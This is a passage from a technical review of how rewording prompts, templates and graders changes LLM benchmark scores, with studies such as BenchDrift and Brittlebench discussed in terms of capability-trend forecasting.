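
Only a subset of the items needs repeated runs, because the repeats are used to measure how much of the variation is due to chance. Zhou found that repeating runs adds little precision to the score itself.

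### The number of wordings

Worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as researchers add wordings. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it answers all K wordings correctly with probability 0.95^K.

| Number of wordings | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all of them | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

The average score is 95% in every column. Best-case accuracy rises for the same reason. A model that is right 5% of the time on each wording will be right on at least one of 20 wordings about 64% of the time.

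Results on real items are less extreme because a model's answers to different wordings of the same item are not independent. If the model has probability p(j) of answering a random wording of item j correctly, the expected worst-case accuracy over K wordings is the average of p(j)^K over the items. A model that always answers 95% of the items correctly and always fails the rest has a worst-case accuracy of 95% for any K. How quickly worst-case accuracy falls as K grows therefore shows whether errors are concentrated in a few hard items or spread over many.

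Thakur and colleagues drew random subsets of their rewordings to measure how many sensitive problems a smaller set would detect. With about 13 rewordings per problem, answers to 67.2% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once. Ten rewordings detected 93% of those problems, five detected 74% and one detected 30%. If every rewording had the same independent 30% chance of detecting each of these problems, five would have detected 83%, so answers to some problems evidently change under many rewordings and others under very few. The worst-case figures are hard to compare between benchmarks because MMLU questions had more rewordings than the mathematics problems.

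The same caution applies to any summary based on an extreme value. Romanou and colleagues define the "drop" for a group of changes as the loss from the worst change in that group. The word-level group contains six changes and each of the other groups contains three, so the word-level group has more chances to include a change that causes a large loss. For Claude Opus 4.5, the word-level drop is 6.5 points, but the average loss over the six changes is 3.2.

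### Trends and reliability claims

To estimate the signed gap for a capability trend, the forecaster should use the same wordings for every model, convert each wording's score to logits before averaging, and report a standard error. Every item appears under both the published wording and the alternatives, so the gap is a paired difference and much of the variation in item difficulty cancels. The standard deviation between wordings, after the variation between runs is removed, gives the scatter σ.

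Other summaries can mislead a forecaster. The range and the worst case depend on how many wordings the researchers tried, so a trend in either may only reflect a change in that number. Rank correlation can stay at 1 when a wording raises every model's score, even if it raises the newest models' scores most. A majority vote scores the model's most common answer across wordings, which is a different way of using the model. On the GSM8K questions in Faghih and colleagues' sample, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average over wordings. Its majority-vote score was 93.6%, which hides most of that gap.

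Claims about reliability concern individual answers, so two suitable measures are worst-case accuracy, provided the number and kinds of wordings are stated, and the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Averages hide such changes. Faghih and colleagues found that average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, while up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting answers. In mathematics, two different wrong numbers count as a conflict, so the 47% figure does not measure how often correct answers were lost.

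### Estimating many templates cheaply

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing a model on all of them with 100 prompt templates would require 1.4 million answers. PromptEval, a method Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the model's score under every template from a small fraction of those answers.

The evaluator starts with a fixed pool of templates and a limit on the number of answers to collect. An algorithm picks a template with the fewest trials so far, pairs it with one of the least-used questions not yet tried with that template, and repeats until it reaches the limit. This spreads the trials about evenly across templates and across questions.

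Next, the evaluator fits a logistic model to the marks:

probability that template i succeeds on question j = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ(i) − β(j)))]

Here θ(i) measures how helpful template i is, and β(j) measures how difficult question j is. This is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to separate pupils' ability from the difficulty of questions. Testing one template on a question also helps estimate how hard that question will be under the others. In more elaborate versions, θ depends on features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so results for one template also help estimate θ for similar ones.

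The fitted model then predicts the missing marks. If a template has real marks of 1, 1 and 0 on three of five questions and predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 on the other two, its estimated score is (2 + 1.2)/5 = 64%. The evaluator does this for every template and sorts the scores to get the full distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get, and the 95th as what an expert prompt writer might get.

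The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks for which they had the full grid of results. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the true and estimated scores after sorting both lists. All versions generally beat simply averaging each template's observed marks. With 200 answers spread over 100 templates, simple averaging has two marks per template, so it can only estimate scores of 0%, 50% or 100%. About 200 answers, roughly 1% of the grid for a typical task, were enough for an accurate median, but extreme percentiles needed more. For the whole of MMLU, the researchers report accurate percentiles over 100 templates from about 28,000 answers, the number needed to run two templates in full. With only 20 templates, the advantage over simple averaging was smaller.

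PromptEval has two limits that matter for its use in a trend. It describes only the templates that the evaluator chose, so a poor choice gives a precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Its logistic model also has no term for how well a template suits a particular question, although Sadrieh found that such pairings caused more than half of the variability per example. The resulting errors can largely cancel in a template's total score, but they make the filled-in marks unsuitable for calculating worst-case accuracy. PromptEval is still a good fit for measuring a wording gap, which needs only the total scores.

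Later work has looked for other ways to save model calls. Messing uses a small pilot study to estimate the terms in his variance formula, then uses each further call where it will reduce the error most. On a pool of 200 MMLU questions, this meant trying more questions first and adding prompts once the questions ran out. When more calls were available, the error was about half that of using a single prompt throughout. Using the calls to run each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method.

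*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a similar method to reduce calls to language models that grade answers. A small classifier predicts which cases will get the same verdict under any wording, and only the others are judged with all five prompts. This reduced the average number of calls per case from 5 to 1.99. Yes-or-no judgments were stable enough for a single prompt, while tasks with more than two possible verdicts needed several.

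## Experiments that change the question or the grader

The results of two of the main experiments on rewording seem to conflict but can both be true, because the experiments varied and measured different things. In 2025, *Flaw or Artifact?* varied the template, looked mainly at average scores, and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity came from poor grading rather than from the models. In 2026, Thakur and colleagues reworded the problems and counted individual answers that changed. They found that most of a strong model's right answers failed under at least one other wording, even with a grader that accepted answers in any format. Capability trends are made of average scores, so a forecaster needs to know how much of each result carries over to the average.

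### Rewording the problems

Thakur and colleagues ran their test program, BenchDrift, on eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (a set of harder multi-step mathematics problems). Each model answered every original problem and every validated rewording once.

Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, best-case accuracy averaged 74.7 points higher than worst-case accuracy. On GSM8K, Phi-4's reported score was 93.4%, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. The table gives the GSM8K results for all eight models. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong under at least one rewording.

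| Model | Reported | Worst case | Best case | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 88.8% | 91% |
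| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 1.4% | 88.6% | 97% |

Phi-4 would score 38.2% only if someone picked, for each problem separately, a wording that it fails, so no user would see that score. The range would also have been narrower with five rewordings per problem, because five detected only about three quarters of the sensitive problems.

The researchers sorted their rewordings into 32 kinds, which varied widely in how many right answers they turned wrong. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of right answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for adding white space. Telling the problem from the viewpoint of a farmer or a detective turned more right answers wrong than replacing the names in it, though it changes no numbers. The kinds ranked similarly across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. If the models' scores also fell by similar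 amounts, rewording would shift a trend's level more than its slope.

The most damaging kind of rewording includes the version of the bookshelf problem that may have lost its measurements. If other rewordings of this kind also dropped information, the 48.9% figure is too high. Models lost 19.6% of right answers when a rewording kept the problem about the same length, 28.9% when it shortened the problem and 34.7% when it more than doubled the length. The researchers argue that wording can't simply be making problems easier, since both shortening and lengthening do harm. However, missing facts could also explain why shorter versions do more harm than versions of about the same length.

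A model's confidence only partly predicts which answers will fail. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its original answer. Models lost 38.1% of the right answers in the least confident group and 18.5% in the most confident group.

These figures don't measure the wording gap, because the average can't be calculated from the best and worst cases. The rates for single kinds of rewording allow a rough estimate. Recasting a problem as a small program turned 41.2% of right answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. A model scoring 59%, the average reported in the study, would lose about 24 points and gain about 9, a net drop of nearly 16. Writing the problem in symbols turned 25.3% of right answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right, for a net drop of about 7 points. These rates combine models and problems of very different difficulty,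 so they give only an order of magnitude, but they do show that most of a 75-point range can cancel out in the average.

### Do stronger models lose more?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Their evidence is the difference between losses and gains. A loss is a problem that the model gets right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewording, and a gain is the opposite. The difference rises almost linearly with the reported score, with a correlation of 0.98 over the 24 pairings. Losses exceeded gains in all twelve pairings with a reported score above 60%, but in only six of the twelve with a lower score.

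Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that scores 94% can lose up to 94 points but can gain only 6. A model that scores 9% can lose only 9 points but can gain up to 91. Suppose that all models are equally sensitive, and each one loses 80% of its right answers and recovers 75% of its wrong ones. If R is the reported score, then

losses minus gains = 0.80R − 0.75(1 − R) = 1.55R − 0.75

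This gives a net loss of 64.5 points for a model at 90% and 2.5 points for a model at 50%, and a net gain of 44 points for a model at 20%. The correlation between net loss and reported score is exactly 1, although all the models are equally sensitive. With more wordings, both shares move closer to 100%, and the net loss approaches 2R − 1, which is positive for every model above 50% and negative for every model below it.

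The real shares were close to the invented ones. Averaged over the 24 pairings, models lost 81% of their right answers and recovered 76% of their wrong ones. If every pairing had matched those averages exactly, the line's slope would have been 1.57. The measured slope was 1.08, because stronger models tended to lose a smaller share of their right answers and recover a larger share of their wrong ones.

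The table shows the same tendency on GSM8K, where the two strongest models lost 59–60% of their correct answers and the three weakest lost 91–97%. On MATH-Hard, the two strongest lost 74% and the four weakest lost 94–100%. The pattern is much weaker on MMLU, where GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 lost 71% and 73%, almost as much as Mistral-7B's 74%. Even in percentage points, Granite-3.3-8B, which ranks fourth, lost the most on GSM8K.

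The share of right answers lost is an imperfect measure too. A weak model gets some answers right by luck or by a narrow margin, and those are the first to fail under another wording. When the GSM8K scores are converted to logits, the worst case is between 2.9 and 4.2 logits below the reported score for all eight models, and this gap does not increase with the reported score. These data therefore give little support to the claim that strong models are more fragile, and a forecaster should not use the 0.98 correlation as evidence that the wording gap grows with capability.

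### Problems with the instruments

Thakur and colleagues call the lack of human validation the most important open question about their exact numbers. They warn that a grader could bias the balance of losses and gains. A grader that accepted borderline answers more readily on rewordings than on originals would create false gains and hide some losses.

When other language models wrote and validated the rewordings and graded the answers, the average distance between best and worst case fell from 74.7 points to between 60 and 62. The paper describes the change in losses, up to 11.9 points, as within the confidence intervals of the individual results, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either side. The choice of models therefore does affect the size of the result.

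Some of the rewordings, such as "content removal" and "added ambiguity", have names that suggest they change the content. BenchDrift applies these only to long problems, and the validator should have removed any that changed the answer. Still, these rewordings make the lack of human checks more serious.

Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K also looks wrong. It got 48.0%, while the older Qwen2.5-7B got 87.6%. A 40-point drop between generations suggests a fault in the set-up, such as replies being cut off at a length limit before reaching the answer. If that happened, some of Qwen3-8B's changed answers would reflect the length of its reasoning rather than how it handled the wording. The two other weak models on GSM8K lost even more of their right answers, so the comparison with the strong models doesn't depend on Qwen3-8B.

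### Paraphrases and average scores

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compared 34 models' average scores on original and paraphrased questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with about 53,000 questions in total. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. The researchers then made 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing either the original or one of its paraphrases for each question.

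On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the mixed versions. Five scored about the same and one scored lower. Most models also did worse on the mixed versions of the other benchmarks. A model counted as "about the same" only if its original score fell within the middle half of its 1,000 mixed scores. With thousands of questions that range is narrow, so even a small drop would put the original score outside it. The counts are therefore good evidence of the gap's direction but little evidence of its size.

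Across all models, the study reports averages of about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, but not an average drop. The two averages may cover different sets of questions. If they cover the same set, the drop would be about 5 points, or 0.2 logits, enough to delay the threshold date on the invented curve by almost five months.

Rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at most about 5% of pairs of models swapped places. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording that shifts scores by a few points can't reorder many models spread that widely. The result is less reassuring for the leading models, whose scores are much closer together.

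Models' answers were less stable than their rankings. For 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, the average model gave more than one answer across the original and its five paraphrases. Letting models reason step by step and take a majority vote raised accuracy by less than 3% and lowered consistency by about 7% for most models that could do this reliably.

Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models below about 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, which the researchers attribute to weak models repeating the same wrong answer. The accuracy figures suggest a simpler cause, that some models always picked the same option number and so were perfectly consistent whatever the question. Six models had almost identical scores on every benchmark and averaged 24%, as they would if they did this. Most of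 the five models that paraphrasing did not affect on MMLU could be among these six.

This design is well suited to measuring a trend because all the models answered the same paraphrases, and they range from BLOOM (2022) to a Mistral model from November 2024. The researchers released every model's answers, so a forecaster could calculate each model's gap in logits and plot it against release date. The researchers compared the gap only with the age of the benchmarks. They found slightly more models with a positive gap on older benchmarks, which would fit contamination, but with six benchmarks the correlation of −0.33 was not significant.

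Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, measured the drop directly for two models with 7 billion parameters. Both models answered questions from ARC, a school science benchmark with an easy and a harder part. Each model answered about 300 questions from each part, first in the original wording and then in the other model's paraphrase.

| Model | Part of ARC | Original | Paraphrase | Gap in logits |
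|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% | 0.30 |

Gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 logits would be serious for a forecast, since the invented curve takes 7 to 14 months to rise by that much. However, the paraphrases had little quality control. The automatic checks rejected only paraphrases that were empty, identical to the original or much shorter. Navarro Carranza then checked by hand and found that some paraphrases had added or lost information. If 7% of the paraphrases were unanswerable and Qwen2.5-7B failed all of those, that alone would explain its 6-point drop on the easy part.

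Sampling error is a smaller problem. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if about one answer in eight changed between right and wrong, the standard error of each drop would be around 2 points. Scores fell in all four comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But testing two models of similar size and age can only show that a gap exists, not whether it grows or shrinks over time.

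### When the grading causes the sensitivity

With two common scoring methods, a harmless change of template can cause a large change in score. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, such as the letters A to D, and takes the most probable as the model's choice, instead of letting the model write a reply. This can misrepresent a model that would normally begin its reply with "I have chosen option C". The other method searches a written reply for a fixed pattern or for words that match the stored answer. On one reading benchmark, a reply of "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the stored answer is "50 years".

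*Flaw or Artifact?* compared these methods with a language-model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve templates per benchmark. Four models were open-weight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were small commercial models from OpenAI and Google. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested reply format.

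The largest change was for Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on the harder part of ARC. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. A score of 25% is no better than guessing, and it is hard to believe that a model that scores 90% with one template can only guess at the same questions with another. With the language-model grader, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

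Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. The last column adds the three commercial models, for which the researchers had no log-likelihood scores.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Language-model grader, same four | Language-model grader, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
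| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two middle columns are the fair comparison, because adding stronger models to a group of weaker ones raises the correlation even if wording matters just as much. With the new grader, the ranking of the four open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, still depended substantially on the template.

For these three benchmarks, the comparison also changed whether the models wrote a reply. They did under the language-model grader but not under log-likelihood scoring, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its own way. The result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, better isolates the effect of the grader because the models wrote replies under both methods. There, the ordinary program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either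 grader, so a program is good enough if it recognises right answers in whatever form the model gives them.

Poor grading can also bias a trend, because it does not affect all models equally. When the researchers tested two older models, the language-model grader raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 37% to 56% (0.77 logits), but Mistral-7B's only from 61% to 63% (0.07 logits). If rigid scoring had understated the oldest model on the invented curve by 0.77 logits and left the other three unaffected, the published slope would be too high by 0.23 logits a year, almost half its value. The early part of the trend would then partly measure how quickly models learned to answer in the expected format. A forecaster who combines old scores from rigid graders with new scores from flexible ones risks a similar error.

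With a good grader, the remaining scatter from templates is small. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation over the twelve templates was between 0.4 and 1.1 points for all seven models. In logits, this is 0.05 to 0.13, less than the 0.2 used in the earlier calculations. The strongest models have some of the larger values in logits because their scores are close to 100%. If σ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the standard error of the slope on the invented curve would be half as large.

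### Stable averages and unstable answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* also provides good evidence that individual answers do change. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, so rigid grading could not have affected this part. Across the combined sample, 73% of questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template, with 86% for ARC-Challenge but only 52% for GPQA Diamond. The paper presents these numbers as a sign of stability, yet almost half of the sampled GPQA questions changed between right and wrong. With 50 questions, the 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Each template was run only once, so chance may account for some of the changes.

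The ARC-Challenge figures are consistent with each other if changing the template affects each question roughly independently. Suppose that 14% of questions are unstable and that each of these is answered correctly under half of the templates. On the standard test set of about 1,170 questions, the score would then have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points across templates, close to the 0.5 measured for Gemma-2. Unstable questions alone can therefore explain the scatter, so any effect that raises or lowers the whole benchmark is probably small. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions and more unstable ones, the same calculation gives 2.5 points.

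Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, separated the effect of wording from chance more thoroughly. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times under each prompt. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions differed by as much as 60 points between these two prompts, in both directions. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most 7 points, so an effect this large must be real, even though the researchers picked out the most extreme questions. The differences balanced out over the whole benchmark.

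Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered performance over the whole benchmark, unlike changes whose effects balanced out. Results also depended on how many of the 100 replies had to be right for a question to count as solved. The models did clearly better than guessing when the standard was most of the replies, but under most prompts they did about as well as guessing when it was all 100. A trend in average scores and a trend in questions that a model always gets right could therefore reach the same threshold at very different dates.

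Rigid grading cannot explain the BenchDrift results, because Thakur and colleagues used a language-model grader throughout. A likelier reason for the larger effect is that they changed the text of the problem and not just the instructions around it. About 13 rewordings per problem changed the result on 67% of their problems, while 12 templates changed it on 27% of the questions that the students marked. The comparison is loose, because the models and benchmarks were different and some rewordings were probably faulty, but it is a reason not to treat a small template effect as proof that question wording has little influence. The paraphrase studies support the same conclusion, since average scores fell even though the template was kept fixed.

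### Graders that depend on wording

A language-model grader also works from a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can change its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that *Flaw or Artifact?* compares scoring methods without measuring how stable the scorer is. They tested 25 language models on four judging tasks, and their figures exclude disagreement between verdicts given under identical prompts.

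Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when the judge rated a summary's coherence from one to five. The loss was 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement is factually correct, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, since the loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low. They had set 2 points as the smallest effect that matters in practice, and only the losses for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded that once they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company.

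These results probably overstate the problem for benchmarks such as GSM8K, because the judges had to decide for themselves whether a statement was true, whereas a benchmark grader compares a reply with a stored answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, language-model grades agreed closely with human ones on most benchmarks, though much less closely on NarrativeQA, where the answers are free text. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* includes two groups of grading prompts that supply a reference answer, but both ask for a rating from one to five, so they don't directly test the right-or-wrong marking that most benchmarks use.

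Agreement between verdicts is also different from bias in the score. If a new instruction changes 5.7% of a grader's verdicts, the benchmark score could move by up to 5.7 points, or stay the same if equal numbers of verdicts change in each direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how many verdicts changed, which puts an upper limit on the possible error in a score but doesn't estimate it.

Graders are least consistent when the choice is close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose between two good replies and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. When a smaller test replaced the grading prompt with an equivalent one, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes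 may be chance, because each majority came from only 20 runs and a nearly even split can reverse even with the same wording. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so a grader would be more consistent on replies that are clearly right or wrong.

The choice of grader can affect the measured scatter even on an easy task. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the standard deviation over templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and 2.0 when Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own. *Flaw or Artifact?* describes the two graders as consistent, which is true for the other six models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a forecaster who switched from GPT-4o-mini to self-grading would get an estimate of σ four times as large.

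A grader with a fixed prompt and version affects a trend much as a fixed template does, so it can bias the slope if it scores the style of newer models differently from that of older ones. Changing the grader partway through the series adds a step to the trend.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured such steps in the marking of student essays. Replacing a grader with a newer version from the same family moved the marks by as much as 13% of the scale. In another comparison, two graders whose marks followed human marks equally well disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated marks from one grader made them more stable but not more accurate. Marking essays takes far more judgment than checking whether a reply says 188 mm, so the steps on most benchmarks should be smaller. During the study, one provider withdrew access to a grader version that the researchers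 were using. When that happens to a benchmark's grader, new models can't be scored on the old basis, and the only way to keep the series consistent is to regrade the older models' stored replies with the replacement grader.

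## Whether sensitivity shrinks as models grow and improve

A published trend is too steep if the wording gap grows as models improve, and too flat if the gap shrinks. In comparisons of models of different sizes and ages, how the gap changes depends on the kind of rewording. Typos and other damage to individual words lower the scores of small open models and Claude Opus 4.5 by about the same amount in logits. Paraphrases written by a language model barely lower most models' scores. Layout changes hurt some large models less than smaller models in the same family, and hurt other large models more.

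### Eight models in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. All eight answered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. Two of the open models also took GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The fifteen changes fall into four families:

- word-level changes: typos, deleted small words, extra spaces, and merged or split words
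- padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt
- augmentation: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrasing: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewrite

The "average worst drop" in the table is the mean of the losses from the most damaging change in each family. The last two columns show wording gaps, calculated from the published accuracies. These gaps average over every change in the family and keep the sign.

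| Model | Score on published wording | Average worst drop (points) | Word-level gap (logits) | Paraphrase gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 11.45 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 5.72 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 4.23 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 4.60 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 6.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 3.57 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
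| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.13 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 2.58 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The average worst drop halves from the smaller to the larger Llama 3.1 model and is lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, so sensitivity seems to shrink with scale. Most of that decline comes from padding and personas. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered scores by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.5 for the 70B version and only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding a persona lowered them by 14.8, 5.3 and 1.0 points. The measure also records improvements as a drop of zero, as it did when both Llama 3.1 models scored about 2 to 3 points higher on the paraphrases than on the published wording.

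The word-level gap hardly depends on the model. It lies between 0.15 and 0.18 logits for six of the eight models. A constant gap of 0.17 logits would move the threshold date on the invented curve about four months later without changing the slope. Typos lower the scores of the three Qwen3 models by nearly the same amount in logits: 0.45, 0.45 and 0.44, in order of size. In percentage points, the same losses are 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5, which looks like steady improvement.

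A forecaster may not want to correct for this gap, since few people misspell half of their words. The paraphrase gap is closer to what a forecaster would need to correct for. It is within about 0.1 logits of zero for every model except GPT-5, and is negative for the Llama 3.1 models and positive for the rest.

Other summaries of the same data show less improvement with scale. Changes to the prompt explain about half of the variance in individual scores for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. The rankings of the six open models were more stable under paraphrasing than when quotation marks or line breaks were added. Average correlations were 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases when the prompt contained no solved examples, but fell below 0.7 for the added quotation marks or line breaks.

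Combining changes usually lowered accuracy further. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points. The researchers tested pairs only on that model, so the result does not show whether larger models are less sensitive to combined changes.

### Reading the GPT-5 result

GPT-5 lost 5.66 points under its worst paraphrase, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which limits how much the model works through a question before answering. It scored below Qwen3 4B on the published wording, so the test does not represent GPT-5 at full strength. GPT-5's paraphrase loss also varies widely between benchmarks. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

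GPT-5's losses also follow an odd pattern. It lost 8 to 9 points from typos and deleted words, and almost none from padding. The other ten changes have little in common, yet each lowered its score by 3.6 to 5.7 points. One of them only adds spaces around punctuation, and no other model lost more than 1.1 points from that. Such a uniform loss could come from a difference between batches of runs, such as an update to the commercial service, rather than from the wording. If a shift of about 4 points separated the batches, GPT-5's true loss from paraphrasing would be around one point. The published figures are not enough to tell, because the researchers ran each wording once.

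Answer extraction also complicates the comparison for weaker models. The models had to put the letter of their chosen option in a marked field, and the grading program read only that field. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt was enclosed in quotation marks and included solved examples. Guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give its answer in the required form. Part of the improvement from 8 to 70 billion parameters therefore comes from following the answer format more often.

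The two benchmarks with written answers have similar problems. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47.6% to 1.8% under word-level changes, mostly because it copied broken words such as "numbe r" from the prompt into its code. Code containing such words cannot run, even if its logic is right. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B scored 65% with the published wording, while Thakur and colleagues measured 87.6% for the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score to 20%. Augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54% to 66%, so the published wording is not always the easiest for a model.

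### Model size in other studies

The clearest evidence that size reduces sensitivity comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They examined 50 open models and measured what happens inside the calculation instead of counting right answers. Their method splits the logit of the correct answer into contributions from single words and from combinations of words. For the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the contribution of the combination is

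I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

Here v is the logit when the model is given only those words of the phrase and the rest are masked. If the four values are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the combination contributes 1.5.

The researchers then change the letter case or separators in the prompt template and recalculate each contribution. The sensitivity score is the change in a contribution divided by its average size under the two templates. If a contribution falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the change and the average size are both 1.0, so the score is 1. A contribution that changes sign always scores 2, the maximum. The average score over the contributions that matter ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B.

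Within a model series, the sensitivity score fell as model size increased. It was also lower for models with instruction training and for prompts that included even one solved example. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, had higher scores than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of parameters. The same trends appeared with paraphrased instructions on open-ended tasks.

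These scores cannot be converted into a wording gap. In the examples that Qin and colleagues plotted, 60–80% of the important contributions changed sign or changed size by at least a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. A larger model could therefore have a steadier internal calculation without any change in the difference between its published and average scores.

Tests of accuracy show no such regular decline. Sadrieh cites a result for Meta's Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B version to 0.156 for the 70B version. The 70B model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. These models date from 2023, so the result is mainly a historical counterexample to the idea that size alone removes sensitivity to rewording.

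A newer counterexample comes from questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, combined four sets of option labels, four punctuation marks after the label and three separators between options to produce 48 formats with the same content. They also rotated the order of the options, so a preference for one position could not explain differences between formats. The table shows their results on V*Bench, a test that uses high-resolution images.

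| Model | Lowest and highest accuracy | Range in points | Range in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.7–81.7% | 9.1 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 78.9–81.5% | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.3–36.3% | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.8–47.7% | 5.9 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 57.2–61.4% | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 67.6–71.8% | 4.2 | 0.20 |

The range shrinks with model size in the Qwen family and grows in the Gemma family. The two small GPT-5.2 models have the same range in points, but the stronger one has a slightly larger range in logits. The full-size GPT-5.2 was not tested. Qwen2.5-VL 7B beat the 32B version in 7 of the 48 formats, so a curve through those two sizes would slope downward in those formats.

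### Why the studies disagree

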